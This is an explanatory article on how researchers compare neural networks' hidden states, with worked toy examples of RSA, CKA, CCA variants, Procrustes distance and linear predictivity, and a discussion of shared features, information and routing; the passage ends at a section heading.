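# Comparing neural computations through hidden states: shared features, information and routing

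## What does it mean to ask whether two networks compute the same thing?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one step influences the next, until the outputs are right often enough. Two training runs can produce equally good answers with very different weights, which makes the resulting networks hard to compare. Brains are similarly hard to compare, since two animals can recognise the same object with neurons that cannot be matched one to one.

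To find out whether two networks work alike, researchers compare their activity between input and output, but they have no agreed method for doing so. In *Mind over metrics* (The Transmitter, 2026), Alex Williams, a neuroscientist at the Flatiron Institute, cites a recent review that counted well over 30 methods.

### Units, layers and hidden states

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron, which holds one number at a time. Typically it takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple curve or threshold. Units come in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), represents a network as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾, where f⁽¹⁾ is the first of L layers and the ring means "applied to the result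 of".

The layers between a network's input and output are called hidden layers. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a hidden layer's units produce for one input. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so a layer of three units gives a point in ordinary space, and a layer of 4,000 units gives a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Stacking the hidden states for N inputs gives the representation matrix, a table in which each row is the hidden state for one input and each column lists one unit's values across all N inputs.

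Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same inputs, so row 17 in each table holds the responses to the same photograph. But the units in column 17 of the two tables have no particular relation to each other, and one table may have far more columns than the other. Most of the technical difficulty in this field comes from this lack of matching columns.

Choosing a hidden layer also cuts the network in two. *A Spectral Theory of Computation* (Renshaw-Whitman, 2026) writes this as X → H → Y, where an encoder ψ maps the input X to the hidden state H and a decoder φ maps H to the output Y, so the whole network is f = φ ∘ ψ. Cutting at another layer leaves f unchanged and changes only which intermediate stage we see. This description is simplest when everything that reaches the output passes through H. Many modern networks, including the transformers used in language models, have skip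 connections that carry signals around a layer, so a cut through that layer alone misses some of the signals.

A brain recording has corresponding parts, but the match is only rough. The stimulus corresponds to X. The hidden state corresponds to what Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) call an activity pattern, which is the list of activities across all measurement channels for one experimental condition. The channels may be single neurons or voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures). The animal's behaviour, or the activity of a region further along, corresponds to Y. But electrodes reach only a small sample of the neurons in a region, the same stimulus evokes a somewhat different response each time, and signals can get from eye to hand by routes that nobody recorded.

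### Function and computation

Suppose two people add 48 and 37. One works in columns, adding 8 and 7 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, for an answer of 85. The other counts up from 48 in tens (58, 68, 78), then adds 7. Halfway through, the first has a 5 and a carried 1, while the second has 78. They compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input, but their intermediate results show that their computations, the ways they produce that output, are different.

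The neuroscientist David Marr made a version of this distinction famous in his book *Vision* (1982). A University of Edinburgh course page, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, describes his example of a cash register. The top level is the theory of addition, with rules such as commutativity. The middle level is the procedure, which starts from the least significant digits and carries when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the hardware, made of wires and transistors. A schoolchild adding with a pencil follows the same procedure without that hardware.

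Trained networks can differ in the same manner as the two adders. Researchers have studied small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. These networks place each number on a circle. On a dial of n numbers, the number p sits at the angle α = 2πfp/n, so its position is (cos α, sin α), where the frequency f is a whole number that sets how many times the count winds round the circle. The second number, q, sits likewise at an angle β. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Zhong and colleagues described in 2023 two ways in which networks go on from there:

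- A "clock" network adds the angles and arrives at (cos(α+β), sin(α+β)). That takes multiplication, because cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
- A "pizza" network adds the two positions and arrives at (cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β), which takes no multiplication at all.

We can tell the clock and pizza networks apart by looking at their hidden states. The clock network's result always lies on the circle and depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The pizza network's result lies in the direction halfway between the two numbers, or in the opposite direction, and moves towards the centre as the numbers get further apart on the dial. This hidden state therefore depends on their difference as well as their sum.

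Clock and pizza networks seem to compute one function in two different ways, but a less detailed description can count both as the same computation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined both kinds on a dial of 59 numbers and found that their neurons fall into groups with regular spacings. In a pizza network, for instance, a neuron in the group with frequency 15 that fires strongly for one number also fires strongly for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, since 59/15 is about 3.93. Each group narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one number. Both kinds of network thus carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a whole number from its remainders. Whether they perform one computation or two depends on how much detail the description keeps,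 and researchers have to choose that level of detail before any measurement can help answer the question.

### Features, information and routing

Even at a chosen level, two hidden states can be alike in several ways. Renshaw-Whitman's draft separates three questions: whether two systems use the same features, whether they carry the same amount of information, and whether they route that information the same way. According to the draft, existing tools conflate these questions.

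A feature is a property of the input that the hidden state varies with. Two networks might both distinguish huskies from wolves, one using the shape of the ears and the other using the snow in the background. They would agree on most photographs but share few features.

Information here means what someone could recover about the input from the hidden state alone. The draft measures the amount of information by how strongly the hidden state and input correlate. But two networks could hold the same amount even if one keeps only an object's shape and the other keeps only its colour. So it also matters which information survives and what kind of readout can recover it, since a simple readout may miss a fact that a more complex one recovers easily.

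Comparing routing means comparing how the decoders use the hidden states. Two loan-scoring networks might both hold an applicant's postcode in their hidden states, in equally readable form, even though only one network's decoder uses it to compute the score. A regulator would care a great deal about that difference, which can't be detected from the hidden states alone.

The wording deserves some caution because of its origin. The author's website, *Fruit of Preterition*, describes the text as a working draft from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that was "written with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The mathematics centres on a "routing matrix", and Renshaw-Whitman has tried it only on toy systems, but the three questions make sense even if it fails.

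Other researchers divide the question differently. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which compares activations, from functional similarity, which compares outputs, and warn that either can be high while the other is low. Williams, in The Transmitter, contrasts predicting one system's activity from the other's with matching their geometry, or how each arranges its responses. Successful prediction means that one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other's activity, though this may work in only one direction. When the geometries match, both systems organise the information similarly. Both of Williams's comparisons concern the hidden state itself, so neither shows how a decoder uses it.

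### Four small networks

A small example that can be checked by hand shows these differences. Each input has two independent properties, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1. For example, the inputs could be drawings, where a is the shape (+1 for a circle, −1 for a square) and b is the colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The four possible inputs are equally likely. Four networks each have two hidden units. Each network's column below, read from top to bottom, is its representation matrix.

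| Input (a, b) | Network 1: (a, b) | Network 2: Network 1 rotated by 45° | Network 3: (3a, b) | Network 4: (a, ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle (+1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (3, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Red square (−1, +1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue square (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |

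In Network 1, one unit responds only to shape and the other only to colour, and the four hidden states form the corners of a square. Network 2's hidden states form the same square, rotated, and each of its units depends on both shape and colour. The first unit outputs zero for red circles and blue squares, and the second outputs zero for red squares and blue circles. The distances between the hidden states are the same in both networks, and a decoder could undo the rotation with two weighted sums.

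Network 3 has the same division of labour as Network 1, but its hidden states form a rectangle instead of a square. Changing the input's shape moves the hidden state three times as far as changing its colour.

Network 4 uses the same four corners as Network 1, but with the red square and the blue square swapped. The red circle, which is opposite the blue square in Network 1, is therefore opposite the red square in Network 4, and its neighbours change too. Network 4's second unit gives the product ab, which is +1 when the two properties have the same sign and −1 when they differ. Colour can still be recovered by multiplying the two units, since a × ab = b, but no weighted sum of them will produce it.

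All four networks give each drawing a distinct hidden state, so a sufficiently flexible readout could identify the drawing in every case. The table stops at the hidden layer, so it doesn't specify what the networks output. If we attached a decoder that outputs shape to Network 1 and a decoder that outputs colour to an exact copy of it, the two networks would have identical hidden states but different routing.

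### Why anyone compares

Comparison has worked well in biology. Williams recalls that scientists in the 1960s found a tight correlation between the thickness of the kidney's inner region and a species' ability to concentrate its urine, and that this was a key clue to the mechanism. Neuroscientists hope to find similar clues by comparing brains with artificial networks, in efforts such as Brain-Score and the Algonauts Project. If a model's hidden states match brain recordings, the model may be a guide to the brain's mechanism.

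Researchers disagree about how much a model's match to a brain reveals about how the brain works. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) found neuroscientists divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that a match between a language model and a brain can constrain hypotheses about mechanism but cannot identify the mechanism by itself. Experimental evidence also gives reason for caution. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models seemed to predict brain activity about equally well, but differences emerged when researchers used them to make images meant to control the firing of monkeys' neurons.

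People who train networks compare them to find out whether separate training runs learn the same thing. The boldest proposal is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024). *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) summarises it as the claim that networks trained on large and diverse data tend to converge on the same representations, and adds that much later work disputes how generally this holds.

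Suppose AI safety researchers spend months locating the part of one model's hidden state that tracks whether a statement is true. They would want to know whether the result holds for the next model, or for the same model after more training. Renshaw-Whitman gives this as a motive for comparing internal computations, but concedes that the draft's method is untested on the models where the need is greatest.

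### Sameness of content

Philosophers encountered this problem well before it had engineering uses. In the late 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that two concepts are similar in meaning when their activity patterns lie near each other in a network's activity space. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this works only within a single space. Two people have different neurons, and networks with different numbers of units have activity spaces of different dimensions, so the proposal does not explain how two minds could share a concept.

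Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* by suggesting a comparison based on distances between hidden states rather than on the axes. For each network, they measure the distance between the hidden states for every pair of inputs, then correlate one network's distances with the other's. The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either network's hidden states doesn't change the correlation.

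They tested it on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To mimic species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways, including raw light intensities, binary digits and a bare serial number, and trained five networks on each encoding. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings stayed above 0.8 for the intensity, binary and one other encoding, and were somewhat lower for the serial numbers.

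A second experiment varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. Those with three to ten, trained on light intensities, correlated 0.934 on average with each other and only 0.232 with the input patterns, so they had not simply copied their inputs. The correlation between networks trained on intensities and networks trained on serial numbers fell to only about 0.3 in this experiment, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Some of the high agreement probably comes from the task, since any network that distinguishes the same five colours has to separate the same groups of samples.

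Churchland took the work as a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). They pointed out that the axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a space of meanings would be properties such as hard or heavy, so a match between neural spaces does not guarantee a match in meaning without further argument. This objection matters less in the colour experiment, where every network saw the same samples and learned the same labels, than it does for two systems with different tasks.

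Their other point applies even to people with no interest in meaning. They argued that two things that are alike but not identical must be alike in some particular way, and that it may matter a lot which way. Networks 1 and 2 have identical distances between drawings but units that do different jobs, while networks 1 and 3 have different distances but units that do the same jobs. We can't say which pair is more alike until we decide what kind of similarity should count.

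## How do the standard measures turn hidden states into one score?

Every standard measure turns two representation matrices, X for one network and Y for the other, into a single number. The columns of X and Y, which represent units, don't match, and Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort the measures into two families by how they deal with this. Linear regression, CCA and Procrustes distance fit an explicit mapping between the two networks' units. RSA and CKA compare every pair of inputs within each network and then compare the two resulting tables, without relating one network's units to the other's.

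The four small networks that classify drawings by shape (a) and colour (b) show how much the choice matters. The table gives scores comparing Network 1, whose two units hold a and b, with each of the other three.

| Measure | Network 2 (Network 1 rotated) | Network 3 (3a, b) | Network 4 (a, ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Pearson correlation of squared distances) | 1 | 0.59 | −0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
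| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Linear predictivity (R²) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The four drawings are the only possible inputs and the networks have no noise, so the disagreements come entirely from the formulas.

Most of those formulas use the following notation. Centring a matrix means subtracting each column's mean. The columns in our example already average zero, so centring doesn't change them. ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and ‖M‖ is the square root of that sum. XᵀY is a matrix with a row for each unit of X and a column for each unit of Y. We compute each entry by multiplying the two units' values on each input and adding up the products.

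### RSA: correlating distances

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed RSA as a way to compare models with brain recordings without first pairing units with recording channels. The procedure, which Laakso and Cottrell had already used on their colour networks, has three steps:

1. For each pair of inputs i and j, compute the distance between their hidden states in X. A common choice is the squared Euclidean distance, dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².
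2. Do the same in Y.
3. Write each network's distances as a list of N(N − 1)/2 numbers, one per pair of inputs, and correlate the two lists.

Four drawings make six pairs. In the order two circles, two reds, red circle and blue square, blue circle and red square, two blues, two squares, the squared distances are:

- Network 1: 4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4
- Network 3: 4, 36, 40, 40, 36, 4
- Network 4: 4, 8, 4, 4, 8, 4

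The correlation between Networks 1 and 3 is 0.59. Both place drawings that differ in shape and colour furthest apart, but in Network 3 a change of colour alone adds little distance. The correlation between Networks 1 and 4 is −0.5 because the pairs furthest apart in Network 1 are among the closest in Network 4. Networks 1 and 4 both have a unit that gives the shape perfectly, so the negative score doesn't mean that they hold opposite information.

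RSA is a family of scores, because the analyst has to choose both the distance and the statistic that compares the lists, whereas CKA and Procrustes fix these by definition (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*). Many researchers use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. This choice alone would raise Network 3's score from 0.59 to 0.87.

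The choice of distance can change the invariances. Early RSA work typically used the correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two hidden states across units. Rotating the hidden states can change this distance, but not the Euclidean distance. For example, the red circle's hidden state in Network 1 is (1, 1), which doesn't vary across units, so r is undefined. In Network 2, after a rotation, it is (0, 1.41) and r is defined. According to van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the correlation distance can also make two stimuli that evoke no real response seem far apart, because two patterns of pure noise have a correlation near zero and so a distance near 1. They describe Euclidean distances, and versions that allow for correlated noise, as now standard.

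### Linear CKA: comparing tables of similarities

CKA uses similarities between inputs instead of distances. In the linear version, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their hidden states, which we get by multiplying the two lists of numbers unit by unit and adding up the products. After centring X and Y, we compute the N × N tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products for all pairs of inputs. The score is the cosine of the angle between these tables, treated as two long lists. We multiply the tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the Euclidean length of each list.

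The sum of those products equals ‖XᵀY‖², so we can also compute the score from the much smaller tables that compare units:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For Networks 1 and 3, XᵀY has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 12² + 4² = 160. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, which gives a length of √32, or about 5.66. YᵀY has 36 and 4, which gives √1312, or about 36.2. The score is 160 / (5.66 × 36.2) = 0.78. For Networks 1 and 4, the only overlap is between the two shape units, so the numerator is 4² = 16, and the score is 16/32 = 0.5.

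Rotating the hidden states doesn't change their dot products, centring removes any shift, and the denominator cancels any uniform rescaling. Stretching a single direction does change the score, but the effect is limited. If Network 3's shape unit gave 100a or 1,000a instead of 3a, its CKA with Network 1 would fall towards 0.71 but not below it, even though colour would account for almost none of the variation in Network 3's hidden states.

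The dot product is one example of a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also tried a kernel whose value shrinks towards zero as the distance between the inputs grows, so that near neighbours count for more. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the dot product, the linear kernel, by default. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed that CKA and CCA can also be interpreted in terms of what linear decoders would recover from each network.

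### How centring reconciles RSA and CKA

Network 4 scores −0.5 on RSA and 0.5 on linear CKA, though both measures compare the same pairs of drawings. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traced such differences to centring. Let kᵢⱼ be the dot product of hidden states i and j. Then the squared distance between them is

dᵢⱼ = kᵢᵢ + kⱼⱼ − 2kᵢⱼ

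Centring the distance table subtracts from each entry its row's mean and its column's mean, then adds back the overall mean. The term kᵢᵢ is constant along row i and kⱼⱼ is constant down column j, so both cancel. This leaves −2 times the centred table of dot products. The factor −2 appears for both networks, so it doesn't affect the cosine between their tables. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and a cosine is therefore exactly linear CKA.

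We can check this on the red circle's row of the distance table, with the columns in the order red circle, blue circle, red square, blue square. The row is 0, 4, 4, 8 in Network 1 and 0, 4, 8, 4 in Network 4. Every row and column in both tables has a mean of 4, so centring subtracts 4 from each entry, which leaves −4, 0, 0, 4 and −4, 0, 4, 0. The products of matching entries sum to 16, and the squares in each row sum to 32. The other three rows give the same sums, so the totals are 64 and 128, and the cosine, which is the CKA score, is 64/128 = 0.5.

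All of that agreement comes from the diagonal, where each drawing's zero distance to itself becomes −4 in both networks. Ordinary RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts one overall mean from the remaining distances, so its score reflects only that the two networks place different drawings far apart.

Leaving out the centring altogether can make unrelated networks look similar. The uncentred cosine between the distance tables of Networks 1 and 4 is 0.83. Williams gives an example with three inputs and two units in which CKA is 0 but the uncentred cosine is about 1/3, which he notes is the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. He leaves open whether RSA should always include centring, but without it, an RSA score of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing as a CKA score of 0.8.

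### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA: matching directions

CCA, which Hotelling introduced in 1936, looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the sums already found in its own network. This continues until there are p pairs, where p is the number of units in the smaller network. Mean CCA is the average of the pairs' correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, though some researchers average the squares instead.

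Networks 1 and 3 both have a direction for shape and a direction for colour. Correlation ignores scale, so 3a correlates perfectly with a, and the score is 1. The shape directions in Networks 1 and 4 also match perfectly, but b and ab are uncorrelated over the four drawings. The two correlations are 1 and 0, so the score is their mean, 0.5.

CCA therefore gives every direction the same weight, however little the activity varies along it. Kornblith and colleagues made the contrast with CKA exact by describing each network through its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its activity varies most, next most, and so on. Let uᵢ be the pattern of X's i-th component across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

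mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CCA and CKA use the same overlaps, but CKA weights them by variance. In Network 3, shape has nine times the variance of colour, and this imbalance alone lowers the network's score from 1 under CCA to 0.78 under CKA.

Equal weighting is risky when some directions are mostly noise, and two variants of CCA try to reduce that risk. SVCCA (singular vector CCA), from Raghu and colleagues in 2017, discards the smallest principal components before running CCA, keeping just enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. The choice of threshold can change the score a lot. Shape accounts for 90% of Network 3's variance, so a 99% threshold keeps both of its directions, and its score with Network 4 is 0.5. A 90% threshold drops colour and leaves only shape, which raises the score to 1.

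PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps every direction but weights the correlations:

PWCCA = Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column for X's j-th unit. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly X's units vary along hᵢ. The weights come from X alone, so the score depends on the order of the networks. Comparing Network 3 with Network 4 gives 0.75, while the reverse order gives 0.5. Rotating X can also change the score, because αᵢ adds up absolute values unit by unit.

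### Why CKA replaced CCA

One argument for CCA's broad invariance is that adjusting the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear transformation of a layer's hidden states. If we replace the hidden states X with XA, where A is an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W, the next layer computes XAA⁻¹W = XW, and the network's output stays the same. Raghu and colleagues concluded that a similarity score should not change under such a transformation.

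Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this invariance becomes useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose X and Y are hidden states from two networks, each with n inputs and p units, where p ≥ n. Suppose also that in each matrix the n rows are linearly independent, so that no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. The proof builds an invertible matrix that turns X into Y:

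1. Add p − n rows to X, chosen so that all p rows are linearly independent. The result, X′, is a square matrix with an inverse.
2. Extend Y to a square matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation give XA = Y.

An invertible linear map can send any n linearly independent points to any other n linearly independent points in the same space. So if the n hidden states in X are linearly independent, and so are those in Y, some invertible A gives XA = Y. If a score s doesn't change under invertible linear maps, then s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third network Z, so X and Y get the same score however different they are.

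Centring causes the problem with one fewer unit, because centred columns sum to zero and so can vary in only n − 1 independent ways. With four drawings, any two networks with three units have a mean CCA of 1, even if their hidden states are random, provided that each network's four hidden states do not all lie in one plane.

Kornblith and colleagues considered this a practical problem because some image networks have layers with more units than there are images in the training set. They also argued that how much hidden states vary along each direction is meaningful, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and training is sensitive to how its inputs are stretched. They therefore proposed CKA, a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling but not every invertible map.

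One test of these measures used ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different random starting weights. It checked how often a layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. This was the case 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, 11.1% with PWCCA and 1.4% with mean CCA. Guessing among the nine layers compared would be right about 11% of the time.

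The gap was much smaller in a second test on transformers trained to translate, where every measure did far better than guessing. When Kornblith and colleagues compared hidden states taken directly after the attention and feed-forward operations, PWCCA (96.1%) and mean CCA (94.9%) both beat linear CKA (86.0%). The image result is good evidence that CCA can fail where CKA works, but CKA doesn't beat CCA on every kind of network. A measure can also find the layer at the same depth even if the two layers don't compute the same thing in detail.

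### Procrustes distance: the best rotation

Procrustes distance asks how closely one set of hidden states can fit over the other if only rotations and reflections are allowed. After centring, it is

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

To compare two networks of different widths, researchers must first give their hidden-state matrices the same number of columns, either by adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix or by reducing both to a fixed number of principal components.

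There is no need to search for the best rotation, because it has an exact formula. A matrix such as XᵀY acts on space by rotating it, stretching it along perpendicular axes and rotating it again. The stretch factors are its singular values, and we can write ‖XᵀY‖∗ for their sum. The squared distance works out as ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗. Dividing the sum of singular values by the sizes of the two matrices gives a similarity that doesn't depend on scale:

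normalised Procrustes similarity = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

For Networks 1 and 3, the singular values are 12 and 4, so the similarity is 16/(√8 × √40) = 0.89. For Networks 1 and 4, they are 4 and 0, so the similarity is 4/8 = 0.5. CKA uses the squares of the singular values, which are 144 and 16 for Networks 1 and 3. This gives the stretched shape direction more weight and lowers their score to 0.78.

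Normalising can change which of two networks is closer to a third. Before normalising, the distance from Network 1 is 4 for Network 3 and 2.83 for Network 4, so Network 4 is closer, even though no weighted sum of its units gives the colour. Network 3 is further away only because its hidden states have larger values. When every network's hidden states are scaled to the same overall size, Network 3 is closer.

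The normalisation also varies between papers. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, which compares models of the forces between atoms, divides the leftover squared distance by the summed variance of the two networks and subtracts the result from 1. On the raw hidden states here, that formula gives Network 3 a score of 0.67. It would give 0.6 to a copy of Network 1 with every value tripled, so a "Procrustes score" is hard to interpret without its formula.

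Procrustes fits a map between units, but we can compute its score without using the units themselves. Williams notes that a simple transformation makes Procrustes scores equivalent to normalised Bures similarity, which, like CKA, compares tables of dot products.

### From scores to true distances

A study of hundreds of networks usually wants to group them or draw a map of them, and for that it needs something that behaves like distance. Mathematicians call a distance a metric if it meets three conditions:

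- The distance is zero only between things that count as equivalent.
- The distance from X to Y equals the distance from Y to X.
- Going through a third point Z is never shorter than going directly, so d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

The last condition is the triangle inequality. If two networks are both close to a third, it guarantees that they are reasonably close to each other. Many clustering methods assume this.

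Subtracting a similarity score from 1 doesn't always give a metric. With normalised Procrustes similarity, the "distance" from Network 1 to Network 4 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The distance from Network 1 to Network 3 is 0.11, and from Network 3 to Network 4 it is 0.33. The total distance through Network 3 is about 0.43, which is less than the direct distance.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, fixed this by using the angle whose cosine is the similarity. The direct route is then 60°, and the detour is 26.6° + 47.9° = 74.5°. In general, they choose a set of allowed alignments and take the smallest distance or angle that any of them achieves. The result is a metric if the alignments preserve lengths and can be undone and combined.

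The triangle inequality follows from those requirements. Let T be the best alignment of Z to X, and S the best alignment of Y to Z. The distances from X to Z and from Z to Y then add up to ‖X − ZT‖ + ‖Z − YS‖. Since T preserves lengths, the second term equals ‖ZT − YST‖, so by the ordinary triangle inequality the sum is at least ‖X − YST‖. Applying S and then T is itself an allowed alignment of Y to X, so the distance from X to Y is at most ‖X − YST‖, and therefore at most the sum.

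Different shape metrics allow different alignments. Allowing all rotations and reflections gives Procrustes distance. Allowing only reorderings of the units is stricter, and lowers the similarity between Networks 1 and 2 from 1 to 0.71. Whitening each network first loosens the comparison by making all its directions uncorrelated and giving them equal variance. For networks of equal width, the cosine of the angle after rotation is then mean CCA, so the arccosine of mean CCA is a metric.

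The set of allowed transformations can also reflect how a layer works. Many image networks apply the same small filters across the whole image and store the results on a grid. If the allowed rotations mix every value on that grid, two networks can count as equivalent even when the image positions in one are scrambled. Williams and colleagues' version for such layers allows rotations among filters but only shifts across the image.

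Violations of the triangle inequality occur in real data. With 1 minus the normalised Procrustes similarity as the distance, they occurred in 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and in about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image networks compared at their first layer. RSA with Spearman's correlation gave 14 violations among the same 1,128 mouse pairs. Switching to the angle also changed how the brain regions clustered. These problems can probably be ignored when comparing three networks, but not when surveying thousands.

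With a metric, Williams and colleagues could represent each network or brain region as a point in an ordinary space of about 20 dimensions, with little distortion of the distances between points. They could predict a network's accuracy moderately well from its position, even when they used only the first layer. However, they warned that the geometry of hidden states may be only loosely related to a network's algorithm, and using a proper metric doesn't change that.

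### Linear predictivity: one-way comparison

Linear predictivity fits each of X's units as a weighted sum of Y's units, and reports how much of X's total variance the fit explains:

R²(X from Y) = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², over all weight tables B

An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction explains none of the variance. Networks 1 and 3 predict each other perfectly, because the only conversion needed is multiplying or dividing by 3. Networks 1 and 4 predict only each other's shape unit, which has half of each network's variance, so R² is 0.5 in both directions.

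The R² generally depends on which network is used to predict the other. Network 4 predicts Network 3 with an R² of 0.9, because shape makes up 90% of Network 3's variance, but Network 3 predicts Network 4 with an R² of only 0.5. A symmetric score gives this pair a single number (0.70 for CKA), which doesn't show that each network lacks something the other has, or that Network 3 lacks much more.

The asymmetry can be useful when a researcher wants to know whether an artificial network contains everything needed to reproduce some recorded neurons. The network may also represent many things those neurons don't, and a one-way score doesn't count that against it. But the asymmetry also makes R² a poor measure of similarity, because a very large network can predict a small one perfectly while having little else in common with it.

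PWCCA is also close to a one-way prediction. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the correlations and the dot products in its formula gives exactly R²(X from Y). Regression has the weakness they proved for CCA, but here it depends only on Y. If Y has at least as many linearly independent units as there are inputs, regression fits any X perfectly. Researchers therefore usually fit B on some inputs and measure R² on others.

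### Invariances compared

The table lists the changes that leave each score the same. It adapts lists by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues to the versions of the measures described here. Shifting all the hidden states by a constant also leaves every score unchanged, as computed here.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Symmetric | True metric |
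|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arccosine of mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions | Yes | No |
| PWCCA | In Y only | Yes | In Y only | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
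| Procrustes angle | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear predictivity of X from Y | Yes | Yes | In Y only | No | No |

The table has no score that ignores only rotations and changes in the size of individual units. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score that ignores both must ignore every invertible linear map, because every such map amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. Anyone who wants Network 2 and Network 3 both to count as the same as Network 1, whatever the rotation or stretch, therefore has to accept CCA's invariance and its need for more inputs than units.

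## Do two networks use the same features?

Two networks can share a feature in three senses:

- They share a unit if one unit in each network responds in the same way across the inputs, up to scale.
- They share a direction if some weighted sum of units in each network gives the same values across the inputs, whether or not any single unit does.
- They share a subspace if two groups of features span the same set of directions, even when the features in one group have no individual counterparts in the other.

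Network 1, from the earlier example, has a unit for shape (a) and a unit for colour (b). Network 2's units are (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, so no unit in one network matches a unit in the other. But the two pairs of units span the same plane. Adding Network 2's units and dividing by √2 gives a, so both networks have a direction for shape. They also share a direction for every other mixture of shape and colour. Sharing a direction therefore means no more than sharing a subspace, unless we have a reason to single out some directions as features.

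Scores that ignore rotation, such as CKA, don't measure whether units match, which is why Networks 1 and 2 got a perfect score.

### Matching units

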